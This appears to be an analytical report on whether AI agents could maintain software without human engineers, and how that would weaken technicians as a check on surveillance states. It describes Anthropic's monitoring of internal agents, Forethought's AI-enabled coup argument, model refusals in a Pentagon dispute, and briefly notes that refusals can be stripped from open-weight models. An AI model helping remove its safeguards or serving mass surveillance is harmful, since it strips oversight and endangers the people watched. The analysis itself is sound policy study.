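An agent with no documentation can read a library's source code, if the mirror contains it, and test how the library behaves. This is slow, and it can mislead the agent because the code shows what the library does now but not which parts its developers promise to keep.

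### Products for isolated networks

Owners can also use a closed model without connecting to the supplier's servers. In 2024 Microsoft said it had put GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a cloud network cut off from the internet, and Google now offers its Gemini models on servers in a customer's own building, including ones with no outside connection. A closed model may be stronger than any open-weight one, but the customer has to rely on the supplier's contract and probably on its technicians.

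Mistral offers to adapt open-weight models for customers who run them on their own machines, and calls this "sovereign AI". In a statement on Mistral's website, the American defence contractor Booz Allen says that in a private test, Mistral Large 4 found as many flaws in source code as other leading models for security work. Booz Allen adds that it can tailor the model for clients with strict rules on where their data may be stored. Lautier reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is also working with the model, and Stanciuc reports that some customers use agents to search the customers' own programs for security flaws.

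All of this involves people. Mistral's named customers have security staff who read the findings, and neither Booz Allen's test nor the companies' announcements cover an agent maintaining software alone for months.

### Keeping the agent's own machines running

A closed network protects the owner from losing access to the model, but the owner's copy can go out of date quickly. For example, further training raised Mistral Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28 to 41 percent in the three weeks between its preview and the release of its weights. If the city replaced its model once a year, its copy would be six months old on average, and open-weight models already trail the best models by months. The length of tasks that models can handle is doubling every four months, so a model that is a year behind could handle only tasks about an eighth as long as the best model could.

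The city might accept that, because its own tasks don't get longer every four months. A model that could maintain the cameras in 2027 could still do most of that work in 2030. But attackers would have the newer models, which might find security flaws in the city's programs that the city's agent missed.

Replacing the model means replacing other software too. For example, Mistral's smaller model, Mistral Small 4, needs vLLM 0.20.0 or later. Older versions load the model but mishandle its tool calls, the messages a model generates to have the harness run a command, according to vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*. A new version of vLLM may need newer GPU drivers, and those drivers may need a newer operating system.

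If the agent carries out these upgrades on the server it runs on, it may be unable to undo a failed one. For example, if a new serving program breaks its tool calls, the model can still write the command to restore the old version, but the harness can no longer run it. The city could avoid this by having the agent upgrade the spare of its two servers first and switch over only after a test task succeeds there. A simple script could also restore the old version if the agent failed to complete a small task within ten minutes.

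Hardware repair is harder to automate. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, an eight-GPU server would have such a fault about every 16 months. A restart clears many of these faults, and running the maintenance agent strains the chips less than training does. But some GPUs fail permanently, and someone has to open the server and replace them.

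Very few companies make replacement GPUs. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so a government that its suppliers distrust could have trouble buying them even if it downloaded the model freely. It could stockpile spare GPUs or buy a repair contract for the servers, which would require giving the contractor's technicians access to the closed network.

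## Company claims and forecasts of smaller engineering teams

Few owners would start by dismissing all their engineers. The city would more likely employ fewer people and have agents write more of the code, as many software companies say they are doing. The companies' statements use several different measures, and most come from firms that sell AI.

### How much of the code AI writes

Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), announced in *Cloud Next '26* that AI generates 75 percent of the company's new code. The share was 25 percent in October 2024 and 50 percent by autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Engineers still approve the code, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*. Google sells the Gemini models that its engineers use.

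The share of code attributed to AI depends on what a company counts. In June 2024 two Google engineers, Satish Chandra and Maxim Tabachnyk, wrote that AI completed half of the characters in the company's code, excluding pasted text from the total. Four months later Pichai put the figure at 25 percent of new code. AI's share had not halved in that time, so the two figures must have measured different things.

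Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines merged into the company's code in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The company's leaders have said 90 percent or more, but those figures include scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers its lower figure conservative because it cannot trace every line that Claude wrote and because the remainder includes code that other programs generated. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published the number.

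Outside the AI companies, the share of code written by AI was much lower at the last count. In January, Fortune (2026) cited a study in *Science* that estimated AI wrote about 29 percent of the Python functions American programmers contributed on GitHub. Microsoft said in April 2025 that the share was about 30 percent for its own code.

A high share of AI-written code does not show that people write less code. Anthropic also says that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 percent of those lines, the engineer would still have written 1.6 times as many as in 2024. The actual figure is probably lower, since Claude's share was above 80 percent, but the agents seem to have added much more code than they replaced.

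Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in work done. In March it asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its best model compared with working without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks that is also too high, because developers tend to overestimate such gains. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer with the AI tools of the time than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster.

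METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that eight times as much code implies at least twice the output per researcher, if each line is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. His condition is doubtful because the agents tested on SlopCodeBench wrote far more repetitive code than people did, though some newer models don't.

Google and Anthropic have both kept growing. Alphabet, Google's parent, had about 183,000 employees at the end of 2024 and about 191,000 a year later, while AI's share of new code at Google was rising fast. Those totals cover every job, so the number of engineers could have fallen. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it would triple its workforce outside the United States.

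### How much of the work AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published a different measure, which covers whole tasks as well as lines of code. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls AI "leading" the work, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

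According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic derived these shares from Slack messages and other internal documents, using its own models for the rating.

At AL5, a system would handle almost the whole maintenance loop without human involvement, from finding a problem and deciding what to do about it to building, testing and releasing a solution. Anthropic reported that none of the work it measured had reached AL5, although few companies have better access to strong models or more engineers who know how to use them.

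For OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an automatic classifier sorted the tasks that researchers gave to agents by how long a person would need for them. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 80 percent of such tasks, fewer than 40 percent of all of them would have succeeded without intervention. Some interventions may have been changes of mind rather than rescues, and the agent might have succeeded without them. However, the figure excludes failed tasks.

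These agents are also expensive. By mid-August OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The top tenth by usage exceeded $7,000 a day. A city engineer would need far less, but cutting staff does not always reduce total spending.

### Four companies that cut or froze their staff

Salesforce sells business software, including an AI agent product called Agentforce. Early in 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company was debating whether to hire any engineers that year. In January 2026 he said he had kept their number "mostly flat" at about 15,000 because AI made them more productive, according to ITPro's *They’re more productive than ever*. In March, LatestLY's *Salesforce Relying on AI Coding Tools To Handle Work* described the same year as one in which Salesforce hired no new engineers. The two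 accounts do not quite fit together, because if 8 percent of the engineers had left during the year, Salesforce would have had to hire 1,200 to keep the number flat.

In June, Benioff extended Salesforce's freeze on hiring software engineers for another year and credited a 30 percent rise in productivity. He also cited a migration that took 13 days instead of 231, according to Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (2026). The 231 days are presumably an estimate, since the company did the migration only once. If the 30 percent is right, 15,000 engineers now do work that would have taken 19,500 before.

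Salesforce as a whole grew from 76,453 employees to 83,334 in the year to 31 January 2026. Much of the increase probably came from acquiring Informatica, a software firm of about 5,000 people whose revenue appears in Salesforce's *RPO Exceeds $72B, Up 14% Y/Y; $15B OCF* (2026). Salesforce also hired 20 percent more salespeople and cut its customer support staff by roughly half.

Little public evidence shows whether the freeze affected reliability. In June 2025 Heroku, a Salesforce service that runs other companies' programs, had an outage of up to 24 hours. An automatic operating-system update that should have been disabled on live servers cut their network connections. Nothing links the outage to the hiring freeze, but an unattended maintenance job caused it and engineers had to repair the damage.

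Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. Its staff fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, mostly because it stopped replacing people who left. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. Its total staff still went on falling, to just under 3,000 by late 2025, although many accounts treat the recruiting as a reversal of the whole policy. The case is limited evidence about engineers, since the assistant answered customers and did not maintain software.

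Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, made the largest cut that a company has openly credited to AI. In February 2026 its founder, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would shrink from over 10,000 employees to just under 6,000, and wrote that smaller teams with AI tools could do more. Block had about 5,500 employees at the end of 2020 and nearly 13,000 three years later, so the cut also undid a hiring boom. Benioff dismissed the layoffs as specific to Block, according to LatestLY. It is too early to tell how well Block's systems will hold up, because software can keep running for a long time after the people who built it leave.

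Twitter is the best public example of what follows a drastic staff cut, although the cut had nothing to do with AI. Elon Musk told the BBC that Twitter's staff fell from nearly 8,000 to about 1,500 within six months of his buying the company in October 2022. Within days of dismissing people, Twitter asked some of them to come back. Many engineers had expected the site to collapse. It kept running, but with more visible faults. On 6 March 2023, links and images stopped working for about an hour after a change to its public API. The newsletter Platformer reported that a single engineer had been working on that project. Twitter showed that a company could run a large service with about a fifth of its staff if it accepted more outages, but it still had hundreds of engineers to fix them.

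Employers attribute few job cuts to AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts layoffs announced in the United States by the reason employers give. In 2025, employers cited AI for about 55,000 of 1.2 million job cuts, or 4.5 percent. The count could be too high or too low, because an employer can cite AI to make a cut sound like progress, or not mention AI when it was a reason.

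### Jobs and output beyond single companies

Payroll data are independent of executives' claims. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers held steady or grew. Their August 2026 update found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Older workers in those jobs have not fallen behind in the same way, which is why the update's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*.

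Remote work is a rival explanation for the fall in jobs for beginners. Many jobs that AI can do can also be done from home, and beginners learn less when nobody experienced sits nearby. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that software engineers who sat near their teammates received more comments on their code, especially if they were new. A company whose staff work from home might therefore hire fewer beginners even without AI. The timing fits imperfectly, since remote work spread in 2020 and the fall began in late 2022. Another possible cause is the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, when many technology firms were overstaffed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same company to allow for shocks to the whole firm, but this would not rule out a cause that affected only its beginners.

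Job advertisements suggest the same mixture of causes. US software postings on the job site Indeed more than doubled between early 2020 and early 2022, then fell to about a third below their pre-pandemic level by mid-2025. Most of that drop came in 2022 and 2023, before AI agents could do much software work.

Official employment figures differ by job title. In the US government's household survey, the number of "computer programmers", who mainly write code to someone else's design, fell by more than a quarter between 2023 and 2025, the Washington Post reported. The much larger group of "software developers", who also work out what to build, shrank by 0.3 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of developers and testers to grow by 15 percent between 2024 and 2034 and the number of programmers to fall by 6 percent. The bureau's projections change slowly and may not account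 for a sudden improvement in agents. But the split between the two titles fits what the companies report, since agents have taken over most of the code writing but much less of the work of deciding what to build.

AI has also increased coding activity much more than it has increased finished software. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). At the top of that range, each release takes more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3). Some of the extra work, such as clean-ups, may improve the software without producing more releases. If not, the rest of the process, including the review that already burdens maintainers, has not kept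 up.

### Forecasts and how earlier ones fared

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within twelve. He did not specify whose code he meant. About seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked the prediction under the interpretation most favorable to him, counting only code at Anthropic. It estimated that AI wrote around half of the merged code there, and about 90 percent on a minority of teams. By then Amodei had said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams and "not uniformly".

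Amodei's prediction was early but not unreasonable. The AI-written share of Anthropic's merged code had passed 80 percent by May 2026, fourteen months after he made the prediction. In the same interview, he also said that a programmer would still have to specify the conditions, the app and the overall design. Most reports left out that part of the forecast.

| Forecast | Date it gave | Result so far |
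|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | About half of Anthropic's merged code in October 2025, over 80% in May 2026 |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Not reached for Anthropic's merged code |
| OpenAI, October 2025: AI works at the level of a research intern | September 2026 | Reached, by OpenAI's own measurements |
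| Amodei, January 2026: AI may do most or all of a software engineer's job | July 2026 to January 2027 | No fully autonomous work in Anthropic's August 2026 measurements |
| OpenAI, October 2025: an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Open |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026: an automated coder | Mid-2028 | Open |
| Eli Lifland, April 2026: an automated coder | Mid-2030 | Open |
| Redwood Research, October 2025: full automation of research engineering | Early 2032 | Open |

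OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the company's two dates in a livestream that The Information reported on. The company announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI both set this goal and judged whether it had met it. The definition also allows for the interventions recorded in OpenAI's own data. For the second date, the company describes an automated researcher that would still work under human supervision.

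Kokotajlo and Lifland belong to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. They define an automated coder as a system that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. Their 2025 scenario *AI 2027* had something similar arriving in March 2027. They later moved their dates back by several years. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then made the dates about a year and a half earlier, after models did better on long tasks than the forecasters had expected, but dates that move this much in a year are a poor basis for laying off engineers.

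Redwood Research's forecast of 2032 is a median estimate, and its author thought full automation before 2029 was plausible. He made the forecast before most of the progress of 2026, so he may have changed his mind.

The four forecasts still open concern leading AI companies, which will have the best models first and can spend hundreds or even thousands of dollars a day on each researcher. Their engineers also work mainly on their own software, and the people who want the changes are nearby. The city would get such a system later, and someone would still need to tell the system what the court had agreed to.

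### Why the last engineers are the hardest to replace

Speeding up part of a job can save no more time than that part takes, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose the city has six engineers who spend 30 percent of their time editing code and the rest on diagnosis, review, releases and talking to users. If agents did all the editing, the work would still need 4.2 engineers. If agents also halved the time spent on the rest, it would need 2.1. Any further cuts would have to come from work that agents do less well.

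Some of the remaining work also does not shrink when there is less code. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) recommends at least eight engineers for a team that provides 24-hour cover from one site, so that each is on call no more than a quarter of the time and always has a backup. Many organisations manage with fewer by asking more of each person. With only one engineer, nobody would be on call for the cameras when she was ill or on a plane.

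Very small engineering teams existed before coding agents. When Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp in 2014, 32 engineers ran a service with 450 million users. The team could stay small partly because the product had few features and because WhatsApp rented its servers from another company, whose technicians maintained them. At the same ratio, a service for a city of half a million people would need about a thirtieth of an engineer, which in practice means one person who works mostly on other things but can be reached and has the passwords.

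Agents have made even smaller teams possible. One engineer supervised the port of Bun, and three began the OpenAI product in which agents wrote every line. The OpenAI team still needed more people and grew to seven. In both projects, people had to correct the agents' instructions at unplanned times when something went wrong.

Anthropic's monitoring gives some idea of how little human supervision there can be. In August, about 30,000 agents worked on its main internal platform at any one time, and a program screened each action before it took effect. The program blocked about one decision in 47,000, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A separate system reviewed the records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automatic checks. Mint reports that about 50 of these a week, or one in 2,000, reached a person. A city with far fewer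 agents might have a case reach a person only once every few months, but that person would have to understand it.

Businesses have little reason to remove these last engineers. Cutting the city's team from six to two would save four salaries, but cutting the remaining two would save only two more, and the first long outage could easily cost more than that. Commercial firms are therefore unlikely to test whether software can go a year without engineers. The owners most likely to try are those who would rather not depend on engineers at all.

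## Security systems without human technical staff

A security ministry might pay a great deal to stop depending on its engineers, because they know what its systems do to people and can tell others or refuse to keep working on them.

### Why rulers depend on people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that AI could end rulers' dependence on other people. Today even dictators need soldiers and officials, as well as workers to run the economy that pays for both. Power is therefore spread among many people who can refuse orders, and their reluctance to carry out illegal or cruel ones has been a crucial check on rulers. AI systems could do the same jobs while obeying one person. Strikes would then lose their force, and a ruler who had seized power could replace even the allies who had helped.

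A ruler would not need a fully automated army to seize power, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions. Even without military AI, AI systems loyal to the ruler in government offices could expand surveillance, censorship and the pursuit of opponents.

Forethought's argument depends on AI far more capable than that of 2025. The systems would outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and would control robots that replace soldiers and manual workers. Forethought doesn't expect such systems to obey a ruler by default, because there would be pressure to make them follow the law. But in a crisis an army might buy them hurriedly, before anyone had settled whether they should follow the law or the head of state when the two conflict.

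Machines that replaced police officers and officials would need maintenance. If people did it, the ruler would depend on a few hundred engineers instead of many thousands of officers. AI agents that could maintain the machines would remove most of that dependence too, and they would not have to be superhuman. This narrower change could therefore come well before the systems that Forethought describes.

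### Lindsay's objection

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that AI will make armed forces "more reliant on people, not less". When one thing becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. In Lindsay's account, current AI makes prediction easier, so good data and human judgment become more valuable. For example, a forecast can give the chance of rain, but the decision to carry an umbrella also depends on how much someone minds getting wet.

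War provides little reliable data because wars are rare and differ from one another, and enemies try to deceive. People on the same side also disagree about their aims. Lindsay therefore expects armies that adopt AI to need more people to collect data, settle goals and adjust the software.

David Parnas, who wrote about ageing software, resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on President Reagan's missile defense program because he thought nobody could make its software reliable. One of his reasons was that military software became reliable only through repairs in the field. The armed forces flew programmers to Navy ships by helicopter to make such repairs, he wrote, but a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for them.

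Lindsay wrote when ChatGPT was new and treated AI as a tool for prediction. Coding agents now do some of the repair and adjustment that he counted as human work, and an agent could run on the ship that Parnas's programmers had to fly to. Lindsay's point about judgment has held up better, because agents still make mistakes when nobody has told them what a program should do.

Lindsay also limits his objection, since he expects automation to work best on standardized tasks with plenty of data and calls surveillance and censorship in authoritarian states a "sweet spot". A camera network in a city at peace is much closer to those tasks than to combat, so his objection is much weaker for the imaginary city's cameras than for combat drones.

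### What technicians have done with their position

Technicians have had the most effect by leaking secrets. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish secret documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator for the US National Security Agency. Two years later Congress ended the agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Keith Alexander, then the agency's director, had meanwhile announced that the agency would cut its roughly 1,000 system administrators by about 90 percent and have machines do the work. How far the agency got isn't publicly known, but it evidently saw its technicians as a risk that automation could reduce, years before language models could write code.

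Other leaks changed less. Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, an anonymous opponent of the war began passing on documents from NTC Vulkan, a Moscow contractor for the army and intelligence services. Newspapers reported in 2023 that the documents described software for hacking and for controlling the internet across a whole region. In Belarus, a group of programmers called the Cyber-Partisans broke into Interior Ministry systems after the disputed election of 2020, with help from former security officers. They published police records and recordings from the ministry's phone taps, but President Lukashenko stayed in power.

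A strike requires many people to stop work at once. In December 2002, workers at Venezuela's state oil company went on strike, including many of the staff who ran its computers, and production fell from about three million barrels a day to well under one million. The government dismissed some 18,000 employees and restored much of the output within months, but it never regained their experience. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, huge numbers of civil servants, railway workers and bank staff stopped work, and many bank branches stayed shut for weeks. Soldiers drove striking railway workers from their housing in Yangon, and the army kept control of the main cities.

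Technicians have had the least effect when they simply left. When staff walked out of Belarusian state television in August 2020, Lukashenko asked Russia for replacement crews, and the broadcasts went on. Russia's digital minister said about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left his country in 2022, but most of them still worked for Russian companies. The government offered those who stayed cheap mortgages and exemption from the military call-up. Moscow's face-recognition cameras kept working, and police used them to detain people on their way to protests. In democracies, too, others have taken over the work. About 4,000 Google employees signed a protest in 2018 against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone video. Google let the contract lapse, and other firms, including Palantir, continued the project.

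These cases probably understate the influence of technicians, because an engineer who quietly talked her ministry out of a system would not make the news. On the public record, however, technicians have been better at exposing security systems than at stopping them, so a state that automated maintenance would mainly be removing people who could expose its systems.

### When suppliers withdraw

Suppliers can also refuse. In January 2025 WhatsApp disclosed that hacking software from Paragon Solutions had targeted about 90 people. One of those it warned was Francesco Cancellato, editor of the Italian news site Fanpage. Paragon sells the software, Graphite, to governments, and Italy's intelligence services were customers.

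Paragon offered Italy a way to find out whether anyone had used its Graphite spyware against Cancellato, and ended its Italian contracts when Italy declined, according to The Record's *Spyware maker cuts ties with Italy after government refused audit*. Italian officials gave different accounts of who ended the contracts. A parliamentary committee reported that the agencies themselves had decided to terminate them, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *What is the Paragon case and what is happening*. Government sources called the decision mutual and said that giving Paragon access to the logs would have exposed sensitive data, according to TechNadu's *Spyware Maker Paragon Cuts Ties with Italian Government Amid Graphite Scandal*. The committee confirmed that Italian services had used Graphite against activists but found no evidence that they had used it against Cancellato. Prosecutors later confirmed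 that somebody had targeted activists and a journalist with it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italy prosecutors confirm activists and journalist targeted with Paragon Solutions spyware*.

A larger case followed in September 2025, when Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defense ministry. Since 2022, Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, had reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites intelligence sources who said Unit 8200's own infrastructure could not hold a whole population's calls. Microsoft acted 50 days after the Guardian published the story.

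Accounts of the damage differ. Israeli officials said the unit had backed up its data and the army had lost no capability. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* describes a hasty move of up to 8,000 terabytes, possibly to Amazon, after the story appeared. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) reports that the unit lost AI tools for large-scale data analysis and that changing providers would take time. Microsoft remained an important supplier to the army.

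Microsoft could act only because people had talked. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had not looked at the customer's data and that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access. Microsoft's staff had also protested for months, and the company had fired five of them, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud*. An agency with fewer people working with its systems would have fewer such sources, so its suppliers would be less likely to learn what they were supporting.

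Some suppliers withdrew after the customer had what it needed. The network company Sandvine ended its licence with Belarus in September 2020, after the government used its equipment to block websites, but the blocking continued. Cellebrite, which makes tools for unlocking phones, stopped selling to Russia in 2021, but Russian investigators kept using the devices they had. The Norwegian phone company Telenor left Myanmar because the army wanted it to switch on interception equipment. It sold its network in 2022 to a company mostly owned by a local conglomerate, and activists feared that the army would get customers' records.

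When a supplier leaves, the customer also loses its updates and repairs. An agent could provide some of these if the customer had the source code, but most suppliers deliver only the compiled program, which is much harder to repair.

### Which jobs would still need someone

The table applies the evidence to a state that runs street cameras and drones. The last column lists faults the state might accept because the system would still do most of what its rulers want.

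| Job | What agents can do now | What still needs a person | What a ruler could accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | Turn a clear report into a patch that usually passes the tests | Noticing that a result is missing or wrong | Missed clips and false matches |
| Updating libraries | Routine updates, and about half of the hard ones | Migrations with unclear requirements | Old software that still runs |
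| Closing security holes | Install suppliers' patches and stop most known crashes | Checking that a patch removed the cause | Very little, since opponents search for holes |
| Handling outages | Restart, roll back and repair many single faults | Failing hardware and several faults at once | A dark district on a quiet night |
| Repairing cameras and drones | Diagnose some faults and order parts | All the physical work | Many broken cameras and lost drones |
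| Adapting drones to an enemy | Rewrite software and run simulations | Test flights and reports from the front | Heavy losses of cheap drones |
| Setting the rules | Draft options and build what someone asks for | Deciding whom to watch, and for how long | Crude rules |

The last column matters more for a police state than for a shop. A retailer that accuses the wrong customer because of a camera error may have to pay damages, but in a police state the person arrested suffers for the mistake. In February 2023 Russian police arrested the scientist Alexander Tsvetkov after face-recognition software found a 55 percent match between him and a sketch of a suspect in a twenty-year-old murder case. He spent about ten months in detention, though colleagues said he was on a distant expedition when the killings took place. A system that is often wrong may still be good enough for a ruler who mainly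 wants people to feel watched.

A ruler could not accept every fault, though. The cameras have to work on the day of a large protest, which is also when opponents would attack them. An agent that mistook an intrusion for a routine fault might restart the server and leave the intruder inside. Errors also do more harm to the regime when they affect its own officials or troops, such as software flagging the interior minister's car or a drone dropping its load on friendly troops.

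The war in Ukraine shows that drones are far from running unattended. Both armies keep changing their drones' radio links and software to get past the other side's jamming. Agents can write these changes quickly, but they need reports on which drones came down and why, and for now those reports come mostly from soldiers and engineers near the front.

Repairing the cameras may take more people than maintaining the software. A national network a thousand times the size of the imaginary city's would have four million cameras. At the failure rate in English councils, about a million would have a fault each year. A technician who repaired four a day for 250 days a year would fix 1,000, so the state would need about 1,000 technicians. They could also refuse, but they would know little about what the software does with the pictures, and the state could train replacements in weeks.

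### Two hundred engineers, ten or two

An invented example shows how automation would change the number of software engineers needed. Suppose a ministry's programs need 80,000 changes a year, and each takes an engineer four hours from first report to release. That is 320,000 hours of work, enough for 200 engineers working 1,600 hours a year each. The next table assumes that agents take over the rest of the changes completely.

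| Changes that need a person | Number a year | Hours | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80,000 | 320,000 | 200 |
| 42% | 33,600 | 134,400 | 84 |
| 5% | 4,000 | 16,000 | 10 |
| 1% | 800 | 3,200 | 2 |

The second row uses Vercel's figure of 58 percent of changes merged without human review. This is only a rough guide, because a review takes much less than four hours and Vercel's staff still decide which changes to make. The last two rows describe something nobody has yet demonstrated, since no published record shows agents choosing, writing and releasing 95 percent of the changes to a large system.

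The figures in those rows are also too low because agents would leave the hardest changes to people. If each of the last 800 changes took 20 hours instead of four, the ministry would need ten engineers, not two. However long the changes took, it would need about eight engineers to have someone on call day and night on the terms Google recommends.

In the last row, 79,200 changes a year would go live without anyone reading them. If one in a thousand had an unnoticed fault, the ministry would add about 79 such faults a year. That rate is optimistic, given how often agents broke working features in long series of changes. The two engineers would have to diagnose the serious faults in programs that change more than 200 times a day.

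### Whether a few loyal engineers are a weaker check

Leaks show most clearly why a small team may be a weaker check. Suppose each engineer independently has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking something important. With 200 engineers, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. With ten it is about 10 percent, and with two it is about 2 percent. A ministry could also choose its two most loyal engineers, pay them very well and watch them closely, which it could hardly do with 200.

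A small group is also easier to threaten. The Myanmar army had to move against whole housing blocks of railway workers, but a ministry with two engineers could coerce them both by confiscating their passports.

However, each remaining engineer would be much harder to replace. In *Anatomy of an AI Coup*, an opinion piece about the automation of US federal agencies, Salvaggio (2025) argues that replacing civil servants destroys what they know about their institution and shifts power to those who understand and control the system's upkeep. If a quarter of a 200-person team had to quit to cripple the ministry, 50 people would have to plan it without an informer finding out, whereas one member of a two-person team could do it alone.

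In July 2008 Terry Childs, who had built much of San Francisco's computer network, refused to give his superiors the passwords, and nobody else could change the network's settings. Police arrested him, and he kept refusing for 12 days before giving the passwords to the mayor. The network kept running the whole time. A court later sentenced Childs to four years in prison.

His case shows the weakness of this kind of power. Software keeps running for a while after its engineers leave, and agents that did the routine work would keep it running longer. The engineers could threaten only that something might go wrong in a few months. They could do immediate damage by deleting data or locking others out, but few would risk prison, and a ministry could require two people to approve such commands.

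A handful of loyal engineers would therefore probably be a weaker check than a large staff. They could bargain hard over pay but would be less able to stop what the system does, and the public would be much less likely to hear about it. This changes if the engineers are outsiders. If the ministry depended on two specialists from a foreign contractor, the contractor's government or shareholders could tell them to stop work.

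### Depending on models and chips instead

A state that replaced its engineers with agents would depend on whoever supplied the model. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested this kind of dependence. The two had signed a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic would not allow its model Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using what it buys for any lawful purpose. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which keeps contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

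Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found one designation to be illegal retaliation for the company's public statements. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that she also found the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a broader law, by two votes to one. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

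Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Since 2018, the court has reversed three rulings that favored the executive, and Morse (2026) expects it to take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

A contract can limit how a model is used, and the model can also refuse requests because of its training. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece sympathetic to the Pentagon, reports that the record in the appeals case describes Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents or intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic developed Claude Gov, a version for such work, but kept its two restrictions.

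Refusals of this kind would probably do little to slow maintenance. If the police chief asked the city's agent to build a tool to list everyone who attended a protest, the agent might refuse. But a request to fix a crash in the export tool looks the same whether the footage will convict a murderer or a dissident. Human engineers would get the same harmless-looking request, but they also read the news and hear from colleagues how the footage is used.

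An owner can also remove most refusals from an open-weight model with a simple edit to its internal workings, as researchers showed in 2024. Running a model locally also prevents the supplier from cutting off access, but the owner still depends on chip suppliers. Suppliers of other equipment can refuse too. Elon Musk confirmed in 2023 that SpaceX had refused to extend its Starlink satellite service to the Crimean coast for a Ukrainian naval drone attack.

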